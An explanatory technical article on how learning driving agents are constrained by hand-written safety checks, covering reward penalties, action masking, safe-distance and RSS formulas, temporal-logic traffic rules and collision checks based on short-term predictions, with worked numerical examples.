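# Constraining learning driving agents with traffic rules and short-term predictions

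## Why a driving agent that learns by trial and error is constrained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to teach simulated vehicles when to overtake, change lane and pull out at a junction. The agent begins with no information about collisions or rights of way, so many designers place a hand-written safety check between it and the vehicle. The check blocks any manoeuvre that would break a traffic rule or that leads to a collision in a short forecast of the surrounding traffic.

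The usual description of these checks comes from Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), who wrote in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* that "conservative rule-based strategies based on traffic rules and short term predictions" can constrain a learning agent. They cited a 2017 workshop paper on lane changing by Mukadam and colleagues, who masked some of the agent's options, and *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* by Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018). Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) repeat the description almost word for word in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* and cite the same two works.

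The phrase was not defined, but the methods behind it make its meaning fairly clear. "Rule-based" means that an engineer wrote the conditions as explicit tests, which training does not change. "Traffic rules" cover what the law and the road permit, such as a speed limit or a minimum gap. "Short-term predictions" estimate where other road users will be in the next moments; Mokhtari and Wagner look half a second ahead. "Strategies" is a loose word, since the tests only narrow the agent's choices and do not drive the car. "Conservative" means that the tests err on the side of forbidding. A hand-written driver that Bouton and colleagues used for comparison is also conservative. At a junction, it estimates when an approaching car would arrive if that car accelerated as hard as possible. Most cars don't accelerate that hard, so the ego vehicle (the one that the agent controls) will sometimes wait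 unnecessarily.

### What the agent decides

*Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the common division of driving decisions into three levels by time scale. Strategic decisions, such as the choice of route, cover minutes or hours. Tactical decisions, such as turns, lane changes and stops, cover seconds. Operational control of the steering and pedals works in hundreds of milliseconds. The learning agents discussed here make tactical decisions. A perception system gives them the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and a lower-level controller turns the chosen manoeuvre into steering and acceleration.

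Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 16.5-metre truck and semitrailer on a three-lane highway with eight cars around it. A standard car-following formula set the truck's speed. Once a second, the agent chose to stay in its lane, change left or change right. To change lanes, it gave the steering controller a new target lane, which the truck took two to three seconds to reach.

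The *state* is what the agent observes at a given moment. Here it consists of 27 numbers: the truck's speed, whether a lane exists on the left and on the right, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each of the eight cars. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The *reward* in this example is the distance covered in the last second as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so at most 1. Choosing a lane change subtracts 1 from the reward. Colliding or driving off the road subtracts 10 and ends the run. Coming within one car length of another vehicle also subtracts 10.

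Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. Hoel and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about 90% of its weight and one a hundred seconds away keeps about 37%. Receiving the full reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each step from state s to state s′, with reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

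Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. As an invented example, suppose that in some state the estimate for changing left is 50, the estimate for staying in lane is 40, and α is 0.1. The truck changes left and hits a car. There is no next state, so the target is −10 and the estimate for changing left falls from 50 to 44. Changing left still ranks first until a second crash in the same state lowers its estimate to 38.6, below the estimate for staying.

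A table of such values would be far too large for a state made up of 27 continuous numbers. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one value per action, so that experience in one state carries over to similar ones. Hoel and colleagues trained theirs on small random batches from a store of the last 500,000 decisions. To keep training stable, they also capped the error from any single experience at one unit, which further limits how much the network can learn from one crash.

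The agent also has to try actions that look inferior, or it would never find out that an estimate was wrong. It usually does this by picking a random action with some probability and the action it rates best otherwise. In the highway example, that probability fell from 1 to 0.1 over 500,000 training steps. An 800-metre run takes at least 32 seconds, so even late in training about three decisions per run were random. Two of the three available actions were lane changes.

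### Learning from crashes

The collision penalty has no effect on the estimates until a collision happens. Hoel and colleagues trained a second agent that controlled speed as well as lane. At first it accelerated most of the time because that brought immediate reward, and it often ran into the back of other vehicles. The agent with three actions instead stopped changing lanes almost entirely. This avoided every collision but left the truck stuck behind slower traffic, and the agent matched the standard reference driver only after about 600,000 steps.

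Both agents completed all of their 1,000 test runs without a collision when they used a network that processed each surrounding car in the same way. With a plainer network, the three-action agent crashed in 2% of runs and the speed-controlling agent in 14%, and training for 20 million steps did not improve these results. So a penalty can teach an agent to avoid the collisions that it meets often. But a thousand runs of 800 metres cover only 800 kilometres, and zero crashes in those runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three per thousand runs. Hoel and colleagues conclude that functional safety is hard to guarantee with machine learning, and they point to a separate layer that verifies a planned trajectory before the vehicle follows it.

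Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* that trial and error is unsuitable on a real vehicle because failures have real consequences. Crashes in simulation hurt nobody, but training there postpones the problem without removing it, because the agent learns to handle only the kinds of situation that the simulator contains.

### Why a larger penalty does not settle the matter

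A designer could make the penalty for a crash so large that the agent will do almost anything to avoid one. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows how large the penalty must be for an agent that learns to overtake. A journey with an accident earns −r, every other journey earns between −1 and 1, and accidents happen with probability p. Accidents then lower the average return by p × r. If that product is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can score better than a careful one, so r has to be much larger than 1/p.

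If the probability of an accident is one in a million per journey, a penalty of a million lowers the agent's average return by one unit, which is comparable to the reward for a normal journey. However, the variance of the return is roughly p × r², where p is the accident probability and r is the penalty. This gives a variance of a million and a standard deviation of about 1,000, while the returns of accident-free journeys differ by at most 2. Estimating the average return to within a tenth of a unit therefore takes on the order of a hundred million journeys. More than a third of all batches of a million journeys would contain no accident, so the reckless policy would look harmless in those batches.

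Raising the penalty further does not help, because making it ten times larger multiplies both the average penalty from accidents and its standard deviation by ten. Their ratio stays at about the square root of the accident probability p, or one to a thousand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered an accident probability of one in a billion, for which the ratio is about one to thirty thousand.

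A small penalty has the opposite problem. In the highway example, a crash loses the agent 10 units plus all later driving reward, which discounting limits to 100. A one-in-a-million risk of losing 110 units lowers the expected reward by about 0.0001. Each lane change subtracts 1 unit, so the agent would gain by accepting that risk on every journey if doing so avoided one lane change every nine thousand journeys or so. Bouton and colleagues saw something similar in simulated junctions, where they gave a plain reinforcement learning agent +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision. In the two scenarios that depended on one road user yielding to another, the agent crossed fastest and collided most often of all the policies they compared. A heavier penalty might have slowed it down, so the result is stronger evidence against that penalty than against penalties in general.

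The variance calculation applies most directly to methods that learn from the return of a whole journey. A deep Q-network learns from single steps, which spreads the noise differently, but it still needs crashes in its data. A store of 500,000 decisions holds at most about 15,600 complete highway runs. If the agent crashed once in a million runs, the store would nearly always contain no crashes. Random exploration adds some crashes, but mostly crude ones that a competent policy would not cause.

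There is a serious theoretical case for penalties. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that in a deterministic system some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that a larger penalty does this too. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied their constraints and outperformed algorithms built for constrained problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a sufficient size. If the agent receives −C at every step after a failure, safe actions rank above fatal ones as soon as

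C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and H is the number of steps within which a vehicle that can no longer be saved actually crashes. For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps, C has to exceed about 1.2 per step. That is a total of roughly 121, nowhere near a million.

The gap between 121 and a million comes from chance. In a deterministic system, a fatal action leads to a crash every time, so the agent weighs a guaranteed loss against a guaranteed gain. In traffic, the same risky merge usually succeeds because another driver brakes, and the penalty has to outweigh the gains from all those successes. Massiani and colleagues note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that a very large one can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem unstable. They also note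 that their result describes the finished policy, not the learning that leads to it. The guarantee weakens if the policy remains partly random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large penalty can then push the chance of failure below any chosen level above zero.

Practitioners have to tune the agent's penalties. According to *ROSARL* (2023), penalties that are too small produce unsafe behaviour, those that are too large may lengthen training, and an expert has to set them again for each new environment.

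### Changing the objective or restricting the actions

Isele and colleagues follow an established division of safe reinforcement learning into methods that modify the objective and methods that constrain the search. A penalty modifies the objective, so every action remains available but dangerous ones earn less reward. They consider this acceptable for robots that can tolerate a few failures, but not where even one failure must be avoided. They also note that rare catastrophes may barely change the expected return.

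In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a common formal model of safe learning, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. If each collision costs 1 and d is one in a million, the constraint keeps collisions below one per million journeys on average, but it does not rule out any particular lane change, and each check that it still holds takes millions of journeys. Algorithms for this model typically raise an internal penalty weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe how this adjustment lags, so that the agent behaves unsafely while the weight is still small and too cautiously once it has grown. Fixed penalties do no better during training, because penalty methods guarantee the safety limit only once learning has converged (*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, 2017).

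A safety check can instead restrict the agent's actions. It removes unsafe actions from the list for the current state, and the agent takes the highest-valued action that remains. If the network assigns a value of 60 to changing left and 40 to staying in lane, a ban on changing left still makes the truck stay. When the check also operates during training, random exploration draws only on permitted actions, so the agent can avoid crashes without first experiencing them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates action masking, in which the agent can choose only from the safe set, from methods that alter an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Guaranteeing safety requires a model that can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

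Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their variance argument and moved the hard limits outside the learner. Their network chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to let pass. A planner that does not learn then searches for a trajectory that fits these desires, keeps to the roadway and avoids the predicted paths of other vehicles. They claim that this always ensures functional safety, but this can be true only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Their one experiment was a merge in which cars cross over from both sides. It used proprietary software, and they call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible test.

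Explicit limits are useful even for an agent that has learned to avoid bad actions. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) notes that variation in the observations or in the trained network can still trigger such an action, and proposes simple rules to filter it out. These rules can be simple because they only need to recognise some bad actions, whereas a complete rule-based driver has to decide what to do in every situation.

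## Turning traffic rules into limits on the agent's actions

Legislators write traffic law for human drivers, who fill in whatever it leaves vague. To apply a rule to a learning agent, an engineer rewrites it as a test that takes the current state and one possible action and returns yes or no. Each rule's test runs on every action on the agent's list, and any action that fails a test is removed from the list.

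Traffic rules are hard to turn into limits on an agent's actions because their wording is often vague. As Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) note in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, engineers describe a car's behaviour in positions, speeds and accelerations, whereas the law uses phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". They first write out the logical structure of a rule with the vague phrase still in it, then replace the phrase with an exact definition, which they verify in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

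### Rules that need only the map and the ego vehicle

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) gives two examples of rules that depend only on the ego vehicle: the bans on crossing a solid centre line and on driving in the wrong direction.

Niu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method*, trained an agent to drive an emergency vehicle along two kilometres of simulated highway. The agent had five actions: do nothing, accelerate, brake, change left and change right. A "rule mask" rejected changing right from the rightmost lane and accelerating beyond the maximum speed. When the mask rejected an action, the agent took the one with the next-highest value. The vehicle accelerated at 3 m/s² and had a maximum speed of 40 m/s. If a step lasts one second, a vehicle at 38 m/s would reach 41 m/s, so the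 mask would reject acceleration.

Tests on lanes also need a map. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues divide a motorway into short stretches of lane called lanelets. The map records the type of each lanelet (main carriageway, access ramp, exit ramp or shoulder), its left and right neighbours, and the line marking on each side. To decide whether the ego vehicle may change left, the test only has to look up whether the current lanelet has a left neighbour open to traffic and whether the line between them is dashed. The answer doesn't depend on how other drivers move, but it can be wrong if the map is outdated or the ego vehicle's position is inaccurate.

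The motorway speed rule from Maierhofer and colleagues combines four limits, and the ego vehicle must not exceed the lowest. The first is the limit for the lane, and the second is the limit for the type of vehicle, such as a truck. The third keeps the vehicle slow enough to react comfortably to traffic regulations. The fourth keeps it slow enough to avoid hitting something just outside its field of view. For example, a car that can see 100 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² must drive at 36 m/s (130 km/h) or less to be able to stop for a stationary obstacle.

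### How large a safe distance has to be

Most collisions involve another road user, so the more important tests also need the positions and speeds of other vehicles. The best-developed test checks the gap to the vehicle ahead. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries use as the basis of their traffic law, requires a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. Pek, Zahn and Althoff interpret this in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles* as a distance that is sufficient even in the worst case, where the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment.

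The safe distance follows from where the two vehicles come to rest. The leader drives at speed v_l and brakes at rate b, so it covers v_l²/(2b) before it stops. The follower drives at speed v_f and needs a reaction time t before its brakes act. It covers v_f t in that time, and then another v_f²/(2b) while braking at the same rate. It stops in time only if the gap plus the leader's braking distance is at least as long as the distance that the follower covers. The smallest sufficient gap is therefore

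d = v_f t + v_f²/(2b) − v_l²/(2b)

measured from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If the leader is so much faster that the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Comparing where the vehicles stop is enough only if they cannot collide earlier, while both are still moving. Equal braking rules this out because, once both vehicles brake, their speeds fall at the same rate, so a faster follower stays faster and the gap is smallest when the follower stops. The argument also holds if the follower brakes less hard than the leader, provided that each braking distance is calculated with that vehicle's own braking rate.

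It fails if the follower has much better brakes. For example, a follower at 28 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay needs 49 metres to stop, while a leader at 20 m/s that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower gains 8 metres on the leader in the two seconds before their speeds match, so with an initial gap of less than 8 metres it would hit the leader while both cars were still moving. Pek and colleagues use a second formula for such cases, which gives the correct 8 metres. With equal braking rates, the simple formula always applies under their conditions.

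### A lane change in numbers

A lane change requires two safe distances in the new lane. The ego vehicle must be able to stop behind the car ahead of it, and the car behind must be able to stop behind the ego vehicle. Pek and colleagues call the space that meets both conditions the *safe free space*.

Suppose that every vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and that the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a reaction time of half a second. The car ahead in the new lane drives at 25 m/s. The safe distance to it is

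30 × 0.5 + 30²/16 − 25²/16 = 15 + 56.3 − 39.1 = 32.2 m

The car behind drives at 33 m/s, and its human driver takes one second to react:

33 × 1 + 33²/16 − 30²/16 = 33 + 68.1 − 56.3 = 44.8 m

An ego vehicle 4.5 metres long therefore needs a gap of 81.5 metres between the two cars. Reaction time accounts for 48 of those metres and the differences in speed for 29.

Several assumptions make this figure conservative. Drivers rarely brake at 8 m/s², an emergency stop, but the calculation allows for it at every moment. It also assumes that the driver behind anticipates nothing, although that driver may see the ego vehicle's indicator or the brake lights further ahead. Assuming equal braking rates, however, can make the figure too low. If the ego vehicle manages only 7 m/s² while the car ahead manages 8, the safe distance between them grows from 32.2 to 40.2 metres.

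The gap must still be at least 81.5 metres when the lane change ends. The car ahead is 8 m/s slower than the car behind, so the gap between them shrinks by 8 metres every second. If the lane change takes four seconds and all three vehicles hold their speed, the gap must be at least 113.5 metres at the start.

Pek and colleagues are even more cautious. No regulation specifies when a driver has to react to a car merging in front, so they assume that the driver behind accelerates fully until the ego vehicle has completed its lane change. The engine limits this acceleration, and the car's speed cannot exceed a maximum set somewhat above the legal limit. With the engine figures from their evaluation, a car at 33 m/s can gain a little over 1 m/s every second. Unless it reaches the maximum speed first, after four seconds it is travelling at about 37 m/s and is 21 metres closer to the ego vehicle.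 The initial gap therefore has to be about 89 metres, almost twice the 44.8 metres in the simple calculation.

They relax the test in one respect. While the ego vehicle is still in its old lane, it may follow the car ahead more closely than the safe distance if it could avoid that car by swerving into the new lane. The time that a swerve takes is

√(2y/a_y) plus the reaction time

where y is the sideways distance and a_y is the largest possible sideways acceleration. Moving 3.5 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes 1.3 seconds, or 1.8 seconds with a reaction time of half a second. At the speeds used above, the ego vehicle would gain 22.4 metres on a fully braking leader in that time. It could therefore follow at 22.4 metres instead of 32.2, but only as long as the space it would swerve into stays free.

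### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper shows that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car with others on every side cannot prevent one of them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and that can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others.

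RSS sets a larger safe distance than the simple formula. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes it out. In the notation used here, it is

d = v_f t + ½ a t² + (v_f + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_l²/(2 b_max)

The follower now accelerates at rate a during the reaction time instead of holding its speed. It then brakes at b_min, a moderate rate it can reliably reach, while the leader brakes at b_max, the hardest plausible rate. Because the follower never brakes harder than the leader, comparing where the two stop is always enough to tell whether they collide.

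The choice of numbers matters a great deal. The table recalculates the lane change under different assumptions, ignoring the time the lane change takes. The acceleration of 3 m/s² and the reduced braking rate of 4 m/s² are only illustrations.

| Assumptions | Distance ahead | Distance behind | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, all vehicles brake at 8 m/s² | 32.2 m | 44.8 m | 81.5 m |
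| Same, but speeds of the other cars uncertain by 5% | 36.0 m | 53.4 m | 93.9 m |
| Same as first row, but slippery road, all brake at 4 m/s² | 49.4 m | 56.6 m | 110.5 m |
| RSS, follower accelerates at 3 m/s², all brake at 8 m/s² | 38.3 m | 59.3 m | 102.1 m |
| RSS, same acceleration, follower brakes at 4 m/s² and leader at 8 m/s² | 100.3 m | 140.3 m | 245.1 m |

The acceleration term adds about 20 metres, and the assumption of gentle braking by the follower adds more than 140. Adopting the RSS formula therefore settles very little until the designer also chooses the braking rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to set these values with regulators. They also want the car to drive with agility, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and hold up traffic. The distance in the last row would not meet that aim on a busy motorway.

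If the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires a "proper response", which in this case means braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also covers two cars driving towards each other in the same lane. Both cars have to stop, so their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling out. Two cars that approach each other at 20 m/s, react in one second and brake at 8 m/s² need 90 metres between them. If one followed the other at the same speed, they would need only 20 metres. A check that applied the car-following formula to overtaking on a two-way road would therefore accept gaps that are much too small.

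### Letting an agent choose among verified lane changes

All of these formulas are short enough to evaluate before every decision. Pek and colleagues require the ego vehicle to stay within the safe free space of each lane it occupies throughout the lane change. If it does and a collision still happens, another vehicle must have broken the rules. This guarantee is about responsibility, much like the one RSS offers, and assumes that the neighbouring cars stay in their lanes while the ego vehicle moves.

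They tested the check on 556 lane changes by human drivers on a California highway, with random emergency braking added in simulation. Every lane change that failed the check led to a collision, and none that passed did. The simulated braking followed the same assumptions as the check, so the result is stronger evidence that the algebra and the program are correct than that the check works in real traffic. Fewer than half of the lane changes passed when the reaction time was one second, although the drivers had completed all of them.

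Mirchevska and colleagues combined formal verification of this kind with a learning agent. Their deep Q-network drives on simulated highways with any number of lanes and learns to change lanes to stay as close as possible to a desired speed. Its state has 13 numbers, about half as many as in the truck example, and they credit this small state with fast learning. The verification ensures that the agent chooses only safe actions. Pek and Althoff co-wrote the paper, so the check probably resembles their test of the safe free space. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) also describe this agent's lane-change policy as based on the safe distance.

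The agent learned its task without causing collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. This suggests that a learner can choose better than hand-written rules even when limited to verified actions. This comparison cannot separate how much verification and learning each contributed to safety.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, extends the idea to more complicated safety requirements and reports that the checks run in real time. Yan and colleagues instead use the safe distance to determine which of their system's deep Q-networks, of which there are up to 11, are active for keeping or changing lane. The simulator supplies the exact position of every vehicle, so their safe distances contain no measurement error. On a road, sensor errors would require a margin like the one in the second row of the table.

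### Right of way

One question a priority rule raises is who has to yield. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, distinguish junctions with traffic lights, junctions with signs and junctions with neither. With signs, who yields can mostly be read from the map. With lights, it also depends on the current signal, and with neither, it depends on where the other vehicles are coming from.

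The other question is whether the ego vehicle would obstruct a vehicle with priority if it went now. Suppose it needs four seconds to clear the junction and a car with priority is 50 metres away, travelling at 12.5 m/s. That car would arrive after exactly four seconds, so the ego vehicle must wait under any test that includes a safety margin. The accuracy of the test depends on how well the other car's speed is forecast.

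Some designers enforce priority with a penalty instead of a prohibition. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) studied two roads that merge into one. They argue that a car that always yields may never get into dense traffic, because human drivers merge by negotiating. They gave the agent a number for its road's priority and set a larger collision penalty for the car that should have yielded. The agent could still pull out in front of a car with priority, but it had to learn when the other driver would make room.

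### Combining tests in three masks

Hu and colleagues did use prohibitions for matters that they considered common sense. Five times a second, their agent adjusts its acceleration by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m/s². It can also brake hard at 4 m/s², and after that it can release the brake. Three masks remove options before it chooses:

- The *kinematic mask* keeps ordinary acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². It was also meant to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 1 m/s³. The ordinary actions already respect that limit, because a change of 0.2 m/s² in a fifth of a second is exactly 1 m/s³.
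- The *traffic-rule mask* enforces the speed limit of 15 or 20 m/s. A merging car may exceed the limit within 100 metres of the merge point, as human drivers do when they accelerate to join the traffic.
- The *safety mask* keeps a distance from the car in front.

The safety mask does not use the worst-case formula. It relies on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard description of how drivers follow one another, to calculate the highest acceleration that the agent may choose:

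a_max [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

Here v is the agent's speed, v₀ is the speed limit and s is the current gap. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum of 2 metres, the distance covered in a set time headway, and a term that grows when the agent is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The exponent δ controls how early the acceleration decreases as the agent nears the speed limit, and is usually 4.

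Suppose the agent is driving at 15 m/s on a road with a limit of 20 m/s, 34 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. With a headway of one second, the desired gap is 17 metres and the highest permitted acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.32 − 0.25), or about 0.87 m/s². If the agent is currently accelerating at 0.8 m/s², the safety mask removes the increases of 0.1 and 0.2. The other two masks allow both increases, but the final mask is the union of all three, so it removes any action that at least one of them removes. The agent can still hold its acceleration, reduce it or brake hard.

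A union of masks is simple to build and extend, since a new rule only adds entries to the list of forbidden actions. But it treats every rule as equally important, so if the speed-limit mask forbids the only action that would avoid a collision, the union forbids it too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes "rulebooks" that rank rules for such conflicts.

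The merging study provides little evidence of how much the masks contributed, because Hu and colleagues gave the same masks to all five methods they compared. Their full method succeeded in all 100 test scenarios, while the other four each failed in 6 to 23. The masks alone were evidently not enough, as one would expect, since the safety mask is based on the car in front and the main danger at a merge comes from a car on the other road.

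### Rules that extend over time

Each test so far checks a single moment, but some rules refer to a sequence of events. Suppose another car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s and the other car at 25 m/s, so the safe distance is 32.2 metres. The ego vehicle now breaks the distance rule through no fault of its own, and a test that requires a safe distance at every instant would reject even gentle braking. Yet braking gently, at 2 m/s², restores a safe distance within two and a half seconds. The ego vehicle has then slowed to 25 m/s, the gap is 13.8 metres and the safe distance has fallen to 12.5 metres.

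*Temporal logic* can express a rule that allows for this. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In the version that Maierhofer and colleagues use for motorways, G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some later moment", P means "at the previous moment" and O means "at some earlier moment". An operator can also carry a time interval. Their distance rule reads, slightly simplified:

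G ( same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬O[0, t_c] (cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance kept )

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Under this rule, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from any car ahead in the same lane, unless that car began cutting in within the last t_c seconds. In the full formula, a cut-in begins when the other car is cutting in now but was not at the previous moment.

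"Safe distance kept" remains a plain comparison of numbers inside the formula. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that verifies driving decisions proposed by a large language model, also defines it as true exactly when the gap exceeds the safe distance. The system checks the rule separately instead of putting it in the model's prompt, where the model might interpret it ambiguously.

Maierhofer and colleagues write each rule in precise everyday language before translating it into logic, so that lawyers can check the meaning without reading formulas. Some of their rules depend on what other vehicles are about to do. One forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the rightmost lane of the main carriageway if a car in front is about to enter that lane from an access ramp. A single snapshot of positions and speeds isn't enough to determine whether the car is about to enter. A program that examines a recording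 can look at what happened next, but a safety check on the road has to predict it.

Under the cut-in rule, two situations with identical positions and speeds can permit different actions, depending on whether the other car cut in one second ago or ten. The safety check therefore needs a timer. If the learning agent's state does not include that timer, the permitted actions will change for reasons the agent cannot observe.

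## Checking actions against short-term predictions of other road users

To apply a right-of-way rule, a safety check must estimate where other cars will be over the next few seconds. It can use the same estimate to detect manoeuvres that would end in a collision even if no written rule forbids them. Isele and colleagues built such a check for a left turn at a junction without signs. The ego vehicle starts from a standstill, and the agent either waits or pulls out at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

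### One check, step by step

Before the agent chooses, the check tests each of the three accelerations:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, supplies the position and speed of every vehicle that the sensors track.
2. The check simulates the ego vehicle's turn at the acceleration in question, one time step after another, until the turn is complete.
3. At each of these steps, it moves every other vehicle forward at its present speed. This is a constant-velocity prediction.
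4. It enlarges each predicted position by 2 metres for detection error, and by a further amount that grows with time.
5. If the ego vehicle's region overlaps another vehicle's region at any step, the check forbids that acceleration.

Waiting is always allowed, so the agent always has an action available. The ego vehicle's predicted position also has a margin, but a smaller one, because the system has access to the vehicle's plan.

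The growing amount in the fourth step follows a quadratic curve. Isele and colleagues fitted the curve to measured errors of constant-velocity forecasts and aimed for a margin of six standard deviations. This shape makes sense because a car that accelerates steadily at rate a is ½at² ahead of its constant-velocity forecast after t seconds.

As an invented example, suppose that the ego vehicle must travel 15 metres to clear the lane of a car approaching from the left. This takes 7.7 seconds if it accelerates at 0.5 m/s², 5.5 seconds at 1.0 m/s² and 4.5 seconds at 1.5 m/s². The other car is 80 metres away and drives at 13.4 m/s (30 mph). Its margin is 2 metres plus 0.2 metres times the square of the elapsed seconds, and the example leaves out the ego vehicle's own margin.

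At the highest acceleration, the ego vehicle clears the lane while the other car is still 20 metres away. This is more than the margin, which has grown to 6 metres by then, so the check permits the action. At 1.0 m/s², the other car would be 6.6 metres away when the ego vehicle clears the lane, which is less than the 8-metre margin. The regions overlap, so the check forbids the action, although the forecast without a margin shows no collision. At 0.5 m/s², the other car arrives well before the ego vehicle clears the lane.

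### Why the check does not try every combination

An action can be harmless in the next step and still lead to a position from which a crash is unavoidable. A thorough check would simulate every sequence of actions that all the vehicles could take. If A is the set of combined actions available in one step and T is the number of steps, there are |A|^T sequences.

Five vehicles that can each speed up, slow down or hold their speed have 3⁵ = 243 combined actions per step. A five-second horizon has 25 steps of 0.2 seconds, which gives 243²⁵ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, too many for any computer to check. Isele and colleagues also cite a proof that finding all safe policies is NP-hard even with a single decision-maker, so no known efficient method works in every case.

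They simplify the problem by first assuming that each vehicle carries out one manoeuvre for the whole horizon. The example still has 243 combinations, but each is now a single future of 25 steps, so the check simulates 6,075 steps. They then assume that each vehicle has only one possible manoeuvre, such as holding its speed, or that the check considers only the most probable one. The work then grows with m × T, where m is the number of vehicles. The example needs 125 position updates for each of the ego vehicle's three accelerations. Doubling the horizon doubles this number, but it squares the number of sequences in the full search.

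The drawback is that vehicles in the simulation cannot react to each other. A real driver may brake when the ego vehicle pulls out, or speed up to close the gap. The growing margin allows for small reactions of either kind, but the method assumes that no driver is trying to cause a crash.

### Learning a left turn behind the check

A designer could use such a check without any learning, by making the car wait when the check predicts a collision and go otherwise. Isele and colleagues point out that this car would always use the same acceleration and leave the same gap. They wanted an agent that adapts to the traffic, and trained deep Q-networks for two different goals.

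One network learned to disturb other drivers as little as possible. It received +1 for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another vehicle braked. The other network learned to stay far from other vehicles. Its reward for a completed turn was 0.1 × (d − 10), where d is the closest it came to another vehicle, in metres, capped at 50. For a timeout, it received −1, −5 or −10, depending on the experiment.

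Each network trained on 20,000 runs in Sumo, an open-source traffic simulator. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model with some random imperfections, and a new car entered with a probability of 0.1 per second. A run timed out 20 seconds after the check first permitted the ego vehicle to go, so a timeout meant that the agent had passed up at least one turn that the check classified as safe.

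Neither network caused a collision during training, and the smallest distance to another vehicle was 4 metres. For the network that learned to keep its distance, passes closer than 10 metres had largely disappeared after about 7,000 runs, and in many runs the closest distance was around 20 metres. Timeouts became more frequent as training went on. Even the closest pass received a reward of −0.6, better than the mildest timeout penalty, so the agent was probably waiting for a larger gap and running out of time. A larger timeout penalty changed how often this happened, but a very large one interfered with learning.

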